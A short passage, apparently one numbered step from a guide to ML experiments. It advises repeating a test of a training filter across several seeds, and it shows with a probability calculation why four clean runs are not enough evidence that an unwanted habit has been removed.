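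4. Repeat the test over several seeds, and measure useful abilities as well as the habit. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filter they tried. If a recipe produces the habit in 30% of runs, four clean runs in a row would occur 24% of the time even if the repair did nothing. It takes nine to bring that below 5%.
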